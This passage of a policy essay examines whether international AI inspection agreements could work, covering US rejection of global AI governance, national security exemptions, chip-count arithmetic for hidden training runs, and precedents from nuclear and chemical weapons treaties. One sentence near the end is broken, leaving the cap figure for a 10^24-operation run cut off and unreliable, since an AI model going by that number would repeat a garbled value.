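Under the June order, American agencies examine American companies' models, and no foreign government or international body gains a right to inspect them. Anthropic's evaluators might publish something that reassures the Chinese or German government, but neither could send its own inspectors or demand an answer. Nuclear oversight has the same division between domestic regulation, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and international inspection, by the IAEA. Domestic testing could still help prepare for an agency like the one Belfield proposes, which would monitor national regimes, but a voluntary framework gives such an agency few rules to monitor.

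The administration has consistently and publicly opposed international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He said the same in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

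Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council on the technology's dangers (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading for controls.

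These statements reject global governance and central control, though they do not expressly rule out a reciprocal deal with China such as the one Daley imagines. But Kratsios also told the Security Council that week that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). In 1967 an American president offered to admit foreign inspectors to win a treaty that Washington wanted, but the present administration is not seeking an AI treaty that would require such an offer.

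## Would a national security exclusion defeat the purpose of AI inspection?

If the United States signed an AI agreement, it would probably ask for a national security exemption, since many domestic AI laws already have one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such exemptions across its sample. The clearest is in the EU AI Act, which excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Governments often don't publish the rules they apply to military AI in place of these laws, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist.

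There are four main objections to putting a similar carve-out into an inspection agreement. The comparisons with the American nuclear exclusion are again inferences.

### An agreement that binds the United States

The United States may lawfully build warheads, so IAEA inspectors can be kept out of American weapons plants without missing anything they are supposed to check. An agreement that limited American AI training would be different, because the Defense Department could break the limit as easily as a company could. A national security exclusion would therefore hide activity that inspectors were supposed to check.

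How much a national security exclusion matters depends on the agreement's aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to ban every party from developing AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, on the premise that one such system, built by anyone, would endanger everyone. A military exemption would make that ban pointless. It would also ruin the more modest agreement that Daley imagines, in which the United States and China warn each other about large training runs, because each government worries most about the other's military projects.

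One reply is to leave military AI out openly and regulate the rest, as Trager, Harack and colleagues propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Private companies develop most of the leading systems, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues therefore expect serious dangers to appear first in the private sector. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they think civilian rules need not wait for it. Civilian rules could also prepare the way for military ones by testing monitoring methods and setting a safety standard that people would come to expect of armies too.

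The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, much as a UN agency audits national aviation regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell them chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter an American laboratory, which would remove much of the reason for an exclusion.

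Even if it excluded military AI, the proposal would be worthwhile if it reduced accidents and misuse involving commercial AI, as it could. But it would do little about a race between governments, and developers who disliked the rules could try to move their work to the military side. The boundary between the two sides is also unclear, because Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who builds it but elsewhere say the distinction depends on how the technology is used. A commercial model that an army buys would be civilian by the first definition and military by the second.

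### Clusters with several uses

Civil and military work are harder to separate on computers than at a nuclear site, where a wall can often divide them. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. In mid-2025 the Defense Department agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Classified work may run on its own computers, but the same model can serve both military and commercial customers, in which case the cluster that trained it has supported both.

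How much an exclusion shields from inspection would therefore depend on its wording. The American nuclear exclusion covers locations "associated with" national security activities, and the Navy counts all defense-funded research as protected. If an AI agreement borrowed those definitions, a company with a Pentagon contract might be able to close its main training cluster to inspectors. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes, so a system sold to both hospitals and armies stays under the law.

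Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips like Nvidia's H100, with 10,000 at classified sites, 30,000 in clusters that mix military and commercial work, and 60,000 in purely civilian use. A narrow exclusion that covered only the classified sites would hide 10,000 chips from inspectors, while a broad one that also covered the mixed clusters would hide 40,000.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the example uses 40 percent of that speed. Ten thousand of them would then perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 292 days. The table also gives times for a run of 10^24 operations, the size above which the draft superintelligence agreement would ban training.

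| Chips hidden from inspectors | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (classified sites only) | 292 days | 3 days |
| 40,000 (mixed-use clusters too) | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 100,000 (everything) | 29 days | 7 hours |

Rivals would have most of a year to notice the larger run under the narrow exclusion, but only about ten weeks under the broad one. The breadth of the exclusion hardly matters for the smaller run, because even the narrow one would let a state break the ban in a few days. A stricter limit on training therefore means that fewer chips can be left uninspected.

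These rough times assume that the state can link all the hidden chips and use them for nothing else, which would be hard if paying customers needed the mixed-use clusters. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls 50 percent of full speed realistic but optimistic, and assumes less precise arithmetic that roughly doubles the chips' speed. On those assumptions, the larger run would take 117 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 40,000. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year, according to an estimate the draft cites. If that continued, the state could get the same result a year later in about a third of the time.

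Spies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, and certainly one with 100,000. But an agreement with an exclusion would allow such a site to exist, so a rival would still have to learn what the chips were doing to detect a violation.

Inspectors may be able to check that without reading anyone's files. The draft agreement would have them monitor total chip use, partly by measuring a cluster's electricity, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A military data center with only slow cables could run existing models for intelligence analysis but could hardly train a large new one, so inspectors would need to check the cables but not the analysis. If this worked at the mixed-use clusters in the example, the number of hidden chips would fall from 40,000 to 10,000.

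Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting a site from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain former missile plants. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the plants. Data centers are harder to monitor this way, because a model can be sent out over a cable. According to the draft agreement, outside measurements would give only "some clues", and real assurance would probably also take cameras, devices on the chips or inspectors in the building.

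Daley also warns that even bare totals give away information. A series of usage reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and reanalyze them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will share less, and its rival, less sure of its compliance, will ask for more access. Checking totals is still the best answer to the problem of mixed use, but a military would have to accept some leakage.

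### Who decides what is secret

The United States alone decides what its nuclear exclusion covers, and it does not have to explain its decisions to the IAEA. Other countries could tolerate this because their security did not depend on inspections in the United States. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, each country would depend on inspecting the other, and China would surely claim any right that the United States kept for itself. If both could exclude 40,000 chips from inspection without giving reasons, each would have to plan for the possibility of a secret 73-day training run by the other.

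The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has helped to develop two versions of a treaty that would take this decision away from individual governments. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the institute. It would create a council of fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Exceptions to the limits on training would need a two-thirds vote, and no state would have a veto. The exceptions are for activities that the agency's head considers safe, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, and secrecy is not a ground for one.

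Neither version exempts military sites. Governments would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and accept monitoring of it. Both versions let the monitoring methods vary with a site's importance to national security. The later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, says that sensitive sites might get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Its commentary acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites may look unfair, but says someone must still verify that no forbidden work is done at these sites. This approach is much closer to managed access than to the American exclusion.

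The later version gives the great powers more control. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Neither government could exempt itself, because the other could veto the exception. But the council must also agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. On the draft's wording, the United States and China could therefore each block a visit to a suspected site on its own territory. Either could also veto a monitoring method that it thought too intrusive for its own bases. Under the first version, a challenge inspection needs only a majority, so eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors to a site in either country.

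The present US administration seems very unlikely to accept that, since it has rejected international control over AI. The best argument for letting each government judge for itself is that no great power will let foreigners decide which of its secrets matter. Reciprocity might also restrain both sides, since every site the United States closed to inspectors would give China an excuse to close another. The nuclear exclusion never faced that pressure. But reciprocity would work only if each side could see how much the other was withholding, and the US Additional Protocol does not require the United States to reveal this.

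### Would other countries copy the exemption?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is in one way a better guide to AI than the nuclear agreements, because it bans a weapon for everyone, including the United States. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that the treaty's inspectors visit many commercial plants as well as military sites, because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. The United States gave itself two exemptions even though it had little reason to hide an arsenal. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that Congress ordered the destruction of the main American stockpile in November 1985, about seven years before the United States signed the treaty.

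One exemption concerns challenge inspections, which the treaty does not allow members to refuse. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998), the president may deny a request to inspect "any facility" if the visit might threaten national security. The other exemption keeps inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Laboratory analysis of samples had earlier helped UN inspectors prove that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into weapons.

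Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes". A few years later, the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) reported that Russia, China, India and some American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions unless the United States dropped them, but it did not report that any had done so. The threats support the fear of imitation but don't prove it, because they are weaker evidence than actual laws would be.

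The exemptions may also have done damage that is harder to see. By early 2004 no country had asked for a challenge inspection, although American officials had questioned the declarations of Iran, China and Russia. The Arms Control Association partly blames the exemptions. A government that reserves the right to refuse inspectors is badly placed to demand that others admit them, and any country it challenged could use the same excuse. The association also grants that American officials may have had other reasons to hold back.

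Another exemption in nuclear safeguards shows that such a rule can go unused for decades and still matter once a few countries want the technology it covers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered submarines, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets any state without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as fueling a submarine. No state did so for half a century, but Brazil and Australia, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have since begun talks with the IAEA about using the rule or its equivalent.

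This exemption has limits that the American one lacks. The state must promise not to use the material in a bomb, and must agree with the IAEA on when inspections stop and resume. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA, however, has no right to approve the military project or learn its secrets.

An AI agreement could use the same approach by requiring governments to report how many chips they were withholding from inspection, but not what the chips were doing. In the example, China or the United States would then know that the other had 10,000 hidden chips and could work out how fast those chips might finish a run. The two countries could also agree to cap the number of hidden chips. A cap of about 8,000 would keep a run of 10^26 operations from finishing within a year. For a run of 10^24 operations, the cap would have to be about 80,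 too few to be of much use to a modern military. The reports would also need checking, since a government could leave some chips out.

Defenders of the American exemptions can reply that the Senate might have approved nothing without them. Opposition to the chemical treaty was strong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* urged senators to demand a new treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) complained of a "massive new, UN-style international inspection bureaucracy". The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

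The dates support only half of this reply. The Senate made the ban on exporting samples a condition of its consent, so that exemption may have won votes. But Congress gave the president the power to refuse inspections in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate had approved the treaty. That power may have helped the implementing law pass, but it cannot have been a condition of the Senate's consent. The security agencies had not insisted on such changes either. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all agreed beforehand that the treaty protected their secrets well enough.
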